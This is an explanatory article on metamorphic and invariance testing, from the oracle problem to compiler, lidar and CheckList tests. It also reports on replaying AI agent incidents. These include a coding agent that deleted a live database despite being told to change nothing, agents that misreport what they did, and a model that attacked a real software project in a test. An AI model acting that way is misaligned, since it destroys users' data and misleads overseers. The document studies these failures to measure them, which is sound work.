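# Metamorphic and invariance testing, and what they can show about an AI incident

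## Testing software when nobody knows the right answer

Metamorphic testing is a way to check software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method for ordinary programs such as search routines and equation solvers, and researchers later applied it to systems that process language. In 2026 investigators used a closely related method to examine a question the original paper did not raise, which was whether an AI agent that had done something harmful once would do the same again in similar situations.

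*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from July 2025, in which a coding agent made by Replit deleted the production (live) database of a business called SaaStr. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

An answer key, a list of inputs with their correct outputs, does not help much here. Everybody already agrees that the deletion was wrong. The open question is about inputs that have not come up yet, and nobody has a key for those, partly because the right action depends on details. For example, running a project's tests after fixing a bug is good practice, but in the version of the Replit case that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, it wipes 1,206 live records because the tests use the live database. The agent may also act differently when given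 the same input twice, so even a complete key would not show how often it goes wrong.

### Test oracles

Software engineers have worked for almost fifty years on how to test a program without an answer key, which they call the oracle problem. A test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct, such as a specification, a table of known answers, or a person who knows the subject. William Howden introduced the term in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues that draws on 694 publications.

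The survey defines an oracle *D* as a partial function that takes a record of what the tester did to the system under test (the program or AI model being examined) and how the system responded, and returns true if the behaviour was acceptable and false if it wasn't. The function is partial because it may have no verdict on some records. Barr and colleagues judge an oracle against a ground truth *G*, a hypothetical oracle that gives the right verdict on every record *a*. *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*, meaning that everything it accepts is acceptable, and complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*, meaning that it accepts everything acceptable. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls it a miss when an unsound oracle accepts wrong behaviour and a false alarm when an incomplete one rejects acceptable behaviour, and therefore treats the oracle as only a tool that helps someone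 decide whether a program passed.

Testers face the oracle problem when they have no usable oracle, or way to tell whether an output is correct, for the outputs they want to check. Elaine Weyuker described the problem in a 1982 paper, "On Testing Non-testable Programs". Weyuker calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if one exists in principle but would take an unreasonable amount of work to apply. The clearest examples are programs that people wrote "in order to determine the answer in the first place".

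Chen and colleagues use route-finding as a numerical example. A program receives a network of points, with a length on each link, and must find the shortest route from *x* to *y*. It returns a route and a distance, say 34. Anyone can confirm that the route exists and that its links add up to 34, but confirming that no shorter route exists is much harder. With only 20 points, each linked to all the others, there are about 17 quadrillion routes between any two of them that visit no point twice. Instead of checking them all, testers can solve the problem again with a second, independently written program, which they call a pseudo-oracle, but it may have errors of its own. In the worked example, the 34 comes from a program with one faulty line, and the fault can't be detected from the number alone.

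In language tasks, the first difficulty is deciding what "correct" means. Suppose a company uses a language model to label product reviews as positive or negative. The natural oracle is a set of reviews labelled by hand. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains that small changes of phrasing can change a model's output and failures can be sparse, so confidence may take millions of inputs, more than most companies can pay people to label. The labellers may also disagree. For example, one may read "It finally broke after eleven years" as a complaint and another as a recommendation.

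Sentiment is still an easy case because there are only two possible labels. When the output is a paragraph, many different paragraphs can be acceptable. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a collection of texts that a language model was asked to write as fluent but incorrect answers. No mechanical check could tell a broken text from one that was merely short, so somebody had to read them. Barr and colleagues observe that most testing without an automatic oracle ends up relying on a person, who brings informal expectations and norms and costs much more than a computer.

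### Language models and agents

A language model takes a text prompt and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software around the model produces a sampled output by drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. Two runs on the same prompt can diverge at any draw, and each then continues from a different text. Developers can have the software take the most probable token every time, which removes most of the variation, though not reliably all of it when a model runs on a provider's servers.

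Wang and colleagues use "agent" to mean a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use and responds to what they return. The tools might be a command line, a mailbox, a browser or a cryptocurrency wallet. The model's output specifies a tool and what to do with it, and the program carries out the call and adds the result to the prompt for the next step. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, use "trajectory" to mean the full record of a run, which consists of the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. When agents repair software, trajectories often run past 40 steps, and a misreading of the request at the start may not show until the end.

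All this makes the oracle problem worse. The same request can have several good trajectories, and which ones are good may depend on who is asking. Huo and colleagues describe correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that testers must judge the spread of outcomes over many runs instead of comparing one output with one expected value, as a conventional test does.

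### Incidents, replays and tendencies

An incident is an occasion when a deployed or tested AI system did something harmful or unauthorised. Wang and colleagues found 199 incidents in public reports that met their narrower criteria, which included that an action the agent chose had caused the harm. Of these, 63 came from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. In 72, the harm happened in ordinary use rather than in researchers' demonstrations or companies' own evaluations, and 62 of those involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent did roughly what it was asked to do but missed an everyday hazard, such as a shared database.

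The record of an incident shows the order of events, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading it cannot establish what caused the failure. The transcript looks the same whether something in it caused the failure or only accompanied it. Telling the two apart requires a replay, which means running the system again from a reconstruction of the incident's conditions, with or without edits.

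How closely an incident can be reconstructed depends on what survives of it. The method in *ReplayRCA* (2026) needs a complete log and a deterministic environment. The software re-executes every recorded action up to a chosen step, checks that each result matches the log byte for byte, substitutes a different action for the original, and lets the agent continue with fresh samples. It also runs a placebo, which repeats the procedure with the original action left in place, because a fresh run may turn out differently by chance alone. After a model attacked a real software project during a UK government test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues edited the model's summary of its own earlier work and let it continue (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). Wang and colleagues, who had only public reports, rebuilt each incident offline, along with a matched control that left out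 only the cause the report had blamed.

A replay can differ from the original run in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then continued from each with a fixed script in place of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot matched each other in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not saved the position in the random number stream that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved it, every copy matched the original. The final score never differed, so someone comparing only final scores would have missed the problem. Because the experiment used no model, it does not show whether differences of this size change what a model does. An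 exact repeat may be impossible for a model on a provider's servers. In that case, the realistic standard is that many replays show the same spread of behaviour as the original conditions would have produced, and an investigator has to measure whether they do.

A tendency is a raised probability of a behaviour across a stated class of situations, as opposed to one occurrence. "Raised" calls for a comparison, and Wang and colleagues supply one. For a model *M*, a harm *h* and a suspected hazard *H*, they define

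$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)]$$

*do(H)* means sessions where the researchers put the hazard in place, and *do(¬H)* means sessions where they removed it. In the Replit rebuild, current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions where the tests used the live database, and in none of the 15 where the tests used a temporary one. Across all 108 rebuilt cases, five models from four companies repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% of control sessions.

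So the deletion does not look like a freak event, at least for present-day models in that setting. The rebuild cannot show whether Replit's own agent had a similar tendency in July 2025, because it uses different models and the researchers had to fill in some of the instructions.

The class of situations matters as much as the comparison. Wang and colleagues ran 15 of their rebuilds another 30 times each with one model. Every rebuild that had produced harm did so again, and every one that had produced none still produced none, which is good evidence that the behaviour is steady when the situation is fixed. They also had a different AI system rebuild 11 of the incidents from the same records without seeing the first versions. The overall harm rates were almost equal, at 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33, but the two sets agreed on whether an incident recurred in only 6 of the 11 cases. With about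 three sessions per rebuild, some of that disagreement is probably noise. Some of it may be real, in which case a behaviour can appear reliably in one rebuild of an incident and not at all in another.

### Wrong output, fault or tendency

People who discuss an AI failure often treat three questions as one: was this output wrong, does the system have a fault, and does it have a tendency? A very small program is enough to show how they differ.

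Chen and colleagues present a routine that looks up a number in a sorted list. It inspects the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the number, and repeats on what is left. An error in one line makes it skip one entry too many whenever it moves to the upper half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, a search for 25 still correctly returns position 6, but searches for 18 and 40 fail because the routine reports both as missing. Working through the list by hand shows that it also misses 10 and finds the other four. How often the routine fails therefore depends on what people look up. It never fails for users who only look up 25, but it fails three times in seven for someone who looks up every number in the list.

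In the Replit case, it is easy to tell whether the output was wrong, because a few lines of code can count the database rows after a session. Wang and colleagues rely on checks of this kind because agents sometimes misreport what they did, and for that one harm the check is a good oracle. It shows whether a single session caused the harm, but estimating how often the agent causes it can take many sessions. By the 95% bound that they use, 15 sessions without harm are still compatible with a harm rate of about 20%. Finding the cause of a failure is harder. As Huo and colleagues point out, a failed run may reflect a defect, an unlucky sample, something in the environment or a mixture, and a developer may be unable to tell which.

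Metamorphic testing was designed to find faults. Chen and colleagues assume that a program contains errors even though its output looks right, and they design further inputs to expose particular errors. With the route-finder, the tester asks for the route back, from *y* to *x*. If every link has the same length in both directions, the distance must again be 34. If it is not, the tester knows that the program has a fault, even without knowing the true distance. A single mismatch is enough to reveal a fault, whether users would meet such an input every day or once in ten years, so it does not show how often the fault would affect them.

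A fault is less clearly defined in a language model than in a conventional program. When a conventional program fails a test, a programmer can trace the failure to some place in the code, correct it and test again. With a language model, Terragni notes, the root cause may lie among billions of parameters learned from data the tester never saw. There may be no faulty line to find, which leaves the tester to study how often the behaviour appears and which changes to the input make it appear or disappear.

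## Metamorphic relations and what a violation proves

Testers usually study the tests that expose an error and pay little attention to the ones that pass. In 1998, Chen and colleagues asked whether passing tests might still contain useful information. They proposed taking an input on which the program seemed to work, together with its output, and building new inputs from that pair. They called the method metamorphic testing because the new tests evolve from the old ones.

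One of their examples is a program that solves systems of linear equations. Suppose a tester gives it these three:

$$x+2y+3z=1,\qquad 2x+2y+3z=1,\qquad 3x+3y+3z=1$$

The program returns *x* = 0, *y* = 0 and *z* = 1/3, and substituting these values back into the equations confirms that they are right. The order of the equations doesn't affect the solution, so the tester swaps two of them and runs the program again. This time it reports that there is no solution. The error is in the step that chooses which equation to use next. It happened not to affect the answer with the original order, so checking that answer could not have exposed it.

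The 1998 report describes such tests one at a time and has no general name for the property that connects the runs, which later researchers called a metamorphic relation. The main use of the method also changed. In a 2018 review, Chen and a different group of colleagues explain that it began as a way to generate tests, and that people soon saw its value for checking outputs without an oracle.

### The definition

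Let *f* be the function that the system under test should compute, with inputs from a set *X* and outputs in a set *Y*. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, define a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of *f* that involves two or more inputs and their outputs. For *n* inputs it is a set of permitted combinations:

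$$R \subset X^n \times Y^n, \qquad n \ge 2$$

Most relations that testers use have a simpler form, which Terragni writes as *R<sub>i</sub>* ⇒ *R<sub>o</sub>*. If the inputs satisfy *R<sub>i</sub>*, the outputs must satisfy *R<sub>o</sub>*. For example, if one input to a program that squares numbers is the negative of the other, the two outputs must be equal.

To run a test, the tester chooses a source input, perhaps at random or from an existing data set, and transforms it into a follow-up input so that the pair satisfies *R<sub>i</sub>*. The tester then runs the system on both inputs and checks whether the outputs satisfy *R<sub>o</sub>*. If they do not, the result is a violation. A person has to think of the relation, but a computer can then do every step for as many pairs as time allows, and nobody has to label the outputs.

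Some relations do not fit the if-then form. Suppose the route-finder from the previous section reports that the shortest route from *c* to *a* runs through *d* and *b* and has length 34. The shortest distances from *c* to *b* and from *b* to *a* must then add up to 34. This relation is valid, but the tester cannot write the follow-up inputs in advance because *b* comes from the first output.

A metamorphic relation need not require equal outputs. If a database query asks for records that meet at least one of several conditions, and the tester deletes one, the new results must be a subset of the old ones. The rule that a sine always lies between −1 and 1 is not a metamorphic relation because it concerns only one input at a time, though breaking it would still reveal a fault.

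### The sine function

A 2016 survey by Segura, Sánchez and colleagues illustrates the method with a property of the sine function: sin(π − *x*) = sin *x*, with angles in radians. Suppose a program returns 0.9438 for *x* = 1.234. Few people could say whether that is right. The follow-up input is π − 1.234, or about 1.9076, and the program returns 0.9521. The two outputs should be equal, but they differ by 0.0083. Rounding to four decimal places can explain a difference of only about 0.0001, so the program has a fault.

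The tester has found the fault without looking up either value. A calculator gives 0.9438 for both inputs, so the second output was the wrong one, but the test does not show this. A program that returned 0.9521 first and 0.9438 second would have failed in the same way.

Suppose the program loses the minus sign on negative results, so that it computes |sin *x*|. It passes this test for every *x*, because sin(π − *x*) and sin *x* are equal and so have the same absolute value. A second relation, sin(−*x*) = −sin *x*, exposes the error. The program returns 0.9438 for both 1.234 and −1.234, when the second output should be the negative of the first. But a program that returns 0 for every input satisfies both relations.

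The tester can add a value that everyone knows, such as sin(π/2) = 1. That catches the program that always returns 0, but it is still possible to construct a wrong program that passes all three checks:

| What the program computes | sin(π − *x*) = sin *x* | sin(−*x*) = −sin *x* | sin(π/2) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|sin *x*\| | passes | fails | passes |
| 0 | passes | passes | fails |
| 2 sin *x* | passes | passes | fails |
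| (sin *x*)³ | passes | passes | passes |

The last program returns 0.8407 for 1.234, which is off by more than a tenth.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A metamorphic relation is a necessary condition for correctness. If every output in a group of related runs is correct, the relation holds for that group. So when the relation fails, at least one output is wrong. When two outputs should be equal and are not, at most one is right, and both may be wrong. The tester needs another source of information to find out which outputs are wrong.

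Satisfying the relation does not prove that the outputs are correct, because two outputs can both be wrong in matching ways. A pass also covers only the inputs that the tester ran, and Chen and colleagues stress in their 2018 review that the program may still violate the relation on some other input. They add that even a complete set of relations, if anyone could write one, might not be equivalent to an oracle.

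Sometimes it is possible to prove that a program satisfies a relation for all inputs, and then a single known answer goes much further. The review gives the example of a function for which *f*(*kx*) = *k* *f*(*x*) whenever *k* is a nonzero integer. Suppose someone proves that a program *P* has this property everywhere, and also confirms that *P*(2) is correct. Then

$$P(2k) = k\,P(2) = k\,f(2) = f(2k)$$

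so the program is correct for 4, for −10, and for every other nonzero multiple of 2. The proof alone would not have been enough, because a program that always returns 0 has the property too.

All of this assumes that the relation is necessary. If it is not, a correct program can violate it, and the tester gets a false positive. For example, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* equals the distance from *y* to *x* only if every link has the same length in both directions. Chen and colleagues warned in 1998 against using this check on directed networks, such as a city with one-way streets.

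A sound relation can mislead if the edit changes more than the tester intended. Researchers at a Fraunhofer centre in Maryland tested a drone's control software by rotating its simulated surroundings, which should have made no difference to how it flew. In some orientations the drone had trouble landing. The researchers had rotated every object except the sun, so a shadow fell on the landing pad. They had found a real weakness in how the drone's vision system handled shadows, rather than rotation.

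### How many relations it takes to replace an oracle

The table of sine programs suggests that each extra relation rules out more faults. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, measured how quickly this happens in five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines. They used a tool to make 4,733 faulty versions, each with one small error such as a wrong arithmetic operator. Computer science students with no practical testing experience then wrote relations for the programs. They worked alone, with three hours of training and 90 minutes per program. The trainers threw out 11 invalid relations, which left 99.

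For each program the researchers compared three ways of finding the faulty versions. Random testing without an oracle could notice a fault only when the program crashed. Random testing with an oracle compared each output with that of the original program. Metamorphic testing used the students' relations, and every method could use up to 1,000 inputs. If the three methods find *n<sub>crash</sub>*, *n<sub>oracle</sub>* and *n<sub>MT</sub>* faulty versions, the score for metamorphic testing is

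$$\frac{n_{MT} - n_{crash}}{n_{oracle} - n_{crash}}$$

A score of 0 means the relations did no better than waiting for a crash, and a score of 1 means they did as well as the oracle.

| Program | Faulty versions | Valid relations | Average number of relations needed for a score of 0.9 | Score with all relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 698 | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Automaton minimisation | 1,660 | 16 | 4 | 1.03 |
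| Multiple knapsack | 1,905 | 27 | 4 | 1.02 |
| Sparse matrix multiplication | 212 | 22 | 3 | 1.18 |
| Set cover | 258 | 18 | 6 | 1.00 |

Scores can exceed 1 because the methods used different inputs, and an oracle cannot reveal a fault on an input where the faulty program happens to give the right answer.

So three to six relations, picked at random from the students' lists, usually did nearly as well as an oracle. A single relation was much less dependable. Of the 99 relations, 19 scored at least 0.9 on their own, but 14 scored below 0.1. Choosing relations that differed from one another also helped. Four people with experience of the method grouped the relations they judged similar, and the researchers compared sets drawn from different groups with sets of the same size drawn at random. In 14 of the 20 combinations of sorter and program, the varied sets found significantly more faults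 on average and gave significantly steadier results.

The relations also exposed three faults that nobody had planted. Two were in the published knapsack program and one was in the matrix program, where a line set entry 0 of a list instead of entry 1. Of the 22 relations for the matrix program, 17 exposed that fault. The researchers corrected all three faults before the main experiment.

Liu and colleagues offer an explanation of why so few relations are enough. Programmers are usually competent, so a faulty program tends to compute something similar to the intended function. Suppose that both functions are polynomials of degree at most *m*. Two different polynomials can agree on at most *m* inputs, so if there are *N* possible inputs, a randomly chosen input misses the fault with probability at most *m*/*N*, which is normally tiny. A handful of inputs will almost certainly distinguish the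 two programs. By analogy, a handful of varied relations should distinguish a faulty program from a correct one.

The explanation works for faults that affect the output on almost every input, but not for a fault that appears on only a few inputs out of millions. The experiment offers little evidence about such rare faults, because with only 1,000 inputs the benchmark oracle would usually have missed them too. The five programs were also small, and students could derive relations that hold without exception from their clear specifications, whereas nobody has a specification like that for what a language model should write.

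### Equivalence modulo inputs

Metamorphic testing has also worked on very large programs, and compilers are the best example. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. An error in the translation can make a correct program misbehave, and the programmer will probably look for the mistake in their own code. *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) described a simple way to find such errors.

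They call two programs *P* and *Q* equivalent modulo a set of inputs *I* if both give the same output for every input in *I*. The programs may behave differently on all other inputs. A correct compiler preserves what each program does, so the compiled versions must agree on *I* as well:

$$P(i) = Q(i)\ \text{for all } i \in I \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{Comp}(P)(i) = \mathrm{Comp}(Q)(i)\ \text{for all } i \in I$$

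In this case the compiler is the system under test, *P* is the source input and *Q* is the follow-up input.

The tool Orion makes *Q* by running *P* on the inputs in *I*, recording which statements never execute, and deleting some of those at random. The deleted statements did not affect the result, so *Q* must give the same outputs as *P* on *I*. But the compiler has to produce code that works for every input, including those that would have reached the deleted statements, so it may optimise *Q* quite differently from *P*.

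One of the starting programs came from the test collection of GCC, a widely used compiler. It contains ten checks that would each stop the program if a value were wrong, but the values are all correct, so none of them ever does. Orion removed the stop instruction from five of the checks. Clang, the C compiler of the LLVM project, had compiled the original program correctly but produced faulty code for the edited one. The edit had made one function short enough for Clang to copy it into the place that called it. One optimisation then combined three one-byte values into a single four-byte read. Another treated that read as invalid because it ran past the end of the data, and left out the instructions that set the values.

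In eleven months Le and colleagues filed 195 bug reports for GCC and LLVM. The developers confirmed 147 as separate bugs and had fixed 110 of them by March 2014. In 95 of the 147, the compiler had produced wrong code, which is worse than a crash because nothing alerts the programmer. None of the original programs had triggered a bug before Orion edited them. The project's page at UC Davis lists a later total of 1,602 bugs, 1,007 of them fixed.

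The result depended heavily on the choice of relation. According to the 2018 review by Chen and colleagues, an earlier group that tested compilers with other metamorphic relations found one fault in GCC and one in another compiler. The result also depended on careful edits. The tool that records which lines run sometimes marks the first line of a loop as unexecuted when only part of that line was skipped. If Orion had deleted the whole loop, *Q* would no longer have been equivalent to *P*, and a correct compiler would have failed the test. Before deleting a statement, Orion therefore checks that nothing inside it ran.

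### Driverless cars and the Uber crash

In 2019, Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun published the results of metamorphic tests on Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. They tested the part that finds obstacles with lidar, a sensor that sweeps a laser around the car and records the points where the light bounces back. One frame normally contains more than 100,000 points. Apollo first discards the points outside a region of interest, the roads and junctions where the car can drive. A neural network then picks out cars, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects from the remaining points.

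Nobody can easily say whether the software has interpreted 100,000 points correctly, but stray points outside the region of interest should not make it lose an obstacle inside. An insect 100 metres away should not hide a pedestrian in front of the car. If *O* is the set of obstacles that the software finds in a frame, and *O′* is the set that it finds after someone adds a few points outside the region, then every obstacle in *O* should also be in *O′*:

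$$O \subseteq O'$$

Zhou and Sun used data that Baidu's engineers had recorded in September 2017. They drew 1,000 frames at random, ran the software on each, scattered 10 extra points outside each frame's region of interest, and ran it again. They repeated the experiment with 100 extra points and with 1,000, drawing new frames each time. To keep the comparison simple, they compared only the number of obstacles detected, and recorded a violation when the second count was lower than the first.

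The software found fewer obstacles in 27 of the 1,000 frames after the researchers added 10 points, in 121 after they added 100, and in 335 after they added 1,000. This affected all four types of obstacle. In one frame, a pedestrian on the road disappeared from the output after the researchers added 10 points somewhere else.

These numbers show clearly that the software had a fault, but they are weaker evidence of how often a car would miss an obstacle. Counting obstacles can miss violations, because the count stays the same if a real obstacle disappears and a false one appears, so the true number of violations may be higher. But some of the obstacles that disappeared may have been false detections in the original frame, in which case the first output was the wrong one. Zhou and Sun also did not test Apollo's radar or the later stages of its processing, which track obstacles from one frame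 to the next. With these, a car might recover an obstacle that the lidar software loses in a single frame. They describe the first result as a 2.7% probability that the car fails to detect an obstacle on the road, which is more than a test of one component on recorded frames can establish.

Zhou and Sun reported the fault to Baidu on 10 March 2018. Eight days later, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. About 24 hours after the crash, Baidu's team replied to Zhou and Sun, confirming the error and suggesting further training of the model on altered data.

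A fault in Baidu's Apollo software is not evidence of the same fault in Uber's, even though the Uber car carried the same type of lidar that Apollo used. Zhou and Sun had no access to Uber's software and did not claim to know what had gone wrong with it.

The investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed to a different kind of failure. Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the car hit her. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it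 not to brake hard in that situation and to rely on the human operator, who had been looking down at a phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch both the road and the driving system. The board also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators.

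Even if investigators had run the same test on Uber's own software, a violation would have shown only that stray points could make that system lose an obstacle, not that they had done so in Tempe. To learn what had happened there, they needed the car's record of that night, which showed that the system had detected the pedestrian.

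## Invariance and directional tests for language systems

The relations in the previous section came from mathematics, the definition of a programming language and the layout of a road. There are no rules that firm for what a sentence means, but some edits clearly should not matter. A complaint about an airline is still a complaint if the passenger flew to Denver instead of San Jose. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) built a method called CheckList around such edits. Zheng and colleagues credit it with pioneering this style of testing for language systems. The paper won the Best Overall Paper award at ACL 2020, a computational linguistics conference.

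"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" (2020) sought to improve on held-out accuracy, the usual measure at the time. Developers set aside part of their labelled data, train on the rest, and report what share of the set-aside examples the system gets right. The set-aside examples usually have the same biases as the training examples, so the score can overstate how well the system will do in use. A single percentage also gives developers little idea of what is going wrong.

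### The CheckList grid

A tester using CheckList fills in a grid. Each row is a capability that a language system needs for almost any task, and each column is one of three types of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten capabilities: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and opposites), robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities such as people and places, fairness, the order of events in time, negation, coreference (working out who "she" is), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. A cell can hold several tests, or none if the combination makes no sense for the task.

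A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. To test negation, the tester might write the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and have a program fill the gaps from word lists. This produces many sentences like "I didn't love the food", all of them negative. Google's commercial sentiment system got 76.4% of them wrong.

In an invariance test, the tester makes an edit that should not change the answer. In one study, the edits switched the locations named in tweets, for example by changing San Jose to Denver in a passenger's tweet about missing something in San Jose. These edits changed the Google system's prediction in 20.8% of cases.

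A directional expectation test, or directional test, uses an edit that should move the answer in a stated direction, or at least not move it in the opposite direction. If the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, the system should not rate the tweet as more positive. When the researchers added negative phrases like this one, Google's sentiment score rose noticeably in 34.6% of cases.

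The software that comes with CheckList helps testers produce test cases in bulk. For example, a language model suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret" for the blank in "I really ___ the flight", and the tester sorts these words into positive and negative lists for use in other templates.

### Which of the tests are metamorphic relations

Let *f*(*x*) be the label that the system gives to a text *x*, and *s*(*x*) a score between 0 and 1 for how positive it rates the text. Let *e*(*x*) be the text after the tester's edit, and *y* a correct label that the tester already knows. The three types of test then check three different conditions:

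| Type of test | Condition | Inputs | Needs a correct label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | *f*(*x*) = *y* | one | yes |
| Invariance | *f*(*e*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) | two | no |
| Directional (after adding a negative phrase) | *s*(*e*(*x*)) ≤ *s*(*x*) + 0.1 | two | no |

Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations of the if-then kind. If the follow-up input is an edited version of the source input, the two outputs must satisfy the equation for an invariance test or the inequality for a directional test. Neither condition includes the correct label *y*, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run these tests on unlabelled airline tweets. In the invariance tests, they counted a failure only when the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

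A minimum functionality test checks the output for one input at a time against an answer the tester supplied, so it is not a metamorphic relation. It resembles checking that sin(π/2) = 1. It needs a test oracle, but one that is easy to provide, since whoever writes the template knows that every sentence it produces is negative.

The grid needs minimum functionality tests as well as invariance and directional tests. Like the sine program that always returns 0, a program that labels every text neutral with the same score passes every invariance test for sentiment and the directional test in the table above. It fails any minimum functionality test that includes a plainly positive sentence.

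Some of the tests that Ribeiro and colleagues call directional are closer to minimum functionality tests with automatically generated labels, because the verdict doesn't depend on the system's first output. In their second task, the system decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. If both questions are about the population of England, and the tester changes England to Turkey in only one of them, the edited pair cannot be duplicates, whatever the system's output for the original pair. Other relations involve more than two inputs. If question *a* duplicates both *b* and *c*, then *b* and *c* must duplicate each other. Two research models of the time, BERT and RoBERTa, broke that rule in 9.7% and 8.5% of cases, respectively.

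### Failure rates in 2019

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment systems that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. The figures are too old to show how current systems behave.

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences with clearly positive or negative adjectives | Minimum functionality | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% |
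| Negated negatives ("The food is not poor.") | Minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't.") | Minimum functionality | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| Switch locations | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Switch people's names | Invariance | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Add random web links and user names | Invariance | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
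| Add a positive phrase | Directional | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

A failure rate here is the share of the tester's chosen cases that the system fails, not the share of customers' messages. Ribeiro and colleagues also published a selection of tests with high failure rates, so their table does not show the average across all the tests they tried.

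The contrast with held-out accuracy is clearer in the research models. BERT was right on 91.5% of ordinary film reviews containing negation, but it failed 84.8% of the simple sentences with negation at the end. Someone who saw only the first figure would have concluded that the model understood negation.

In the fairness tests, all three commercial systems correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the systems were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". BERT failed them, always labelling the sentence negative when the identity word was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it was "Asian" or "straight". A version of BERT trained for reading comprehension showed gender bias about jobs. When told that John is not a doctor and Mary is, and asked who is a doctor, it picked the man in 89.1% of such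 cases. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly picked the woman in only 3.2%. For secretaries the bias was reversed, and it wrongly chose the man in 4.0% of cases and the woman in 60.5%.

### The user studies

Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment system in the table, to find out whether CheckList would help people who already tested their systems carefully. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, about half of them minimum functionality tests and the rest split fairly evenly between the other two types. There was time to implement about 20. The team found many bugs they had not known about and said they would adopt the method. The session had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of those bugs five hours of ordinary testing would have found.

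In the second study, eighteen people with at least intermediate experience of language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities, spent two hours testing BERT on the Quora task. A control group of six got no guidance, six got short descriptions of the capabilities, and six got both the descriptions and the template software.

| Average per participant | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
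|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list of capabilities, which took almost no effort to provide. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but another person later rated the same bugs and gave nearly identical totals. With six people in each group, the exact averages are not very reliable, though the gap between 2.2 and 5.5 is large.

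Because time was short, the researchers asked participants to write only minimum functionality tests. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a checklist of capabilities helps people test, but it doesn't show whether invariance or directional tests are useful. The evidence for those tests comes from the failures they exposed in the commercial systems and from the Microsoft session.

### Contrast sets, counterfactual data and adversarial examples

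Three other methods also edit a text slightly and look at what the system does, and people often confuse them with invariance tests.

A contrast set is a small group of edited versions of one test example, usually made so that the right answer changes. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that a data set's creators write the edits, because they know best what it should test. In one case, the system receives two photographs and must say whether a sentence about them is true. The original sentence mentions two similar chow dogs face to face. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes it false.

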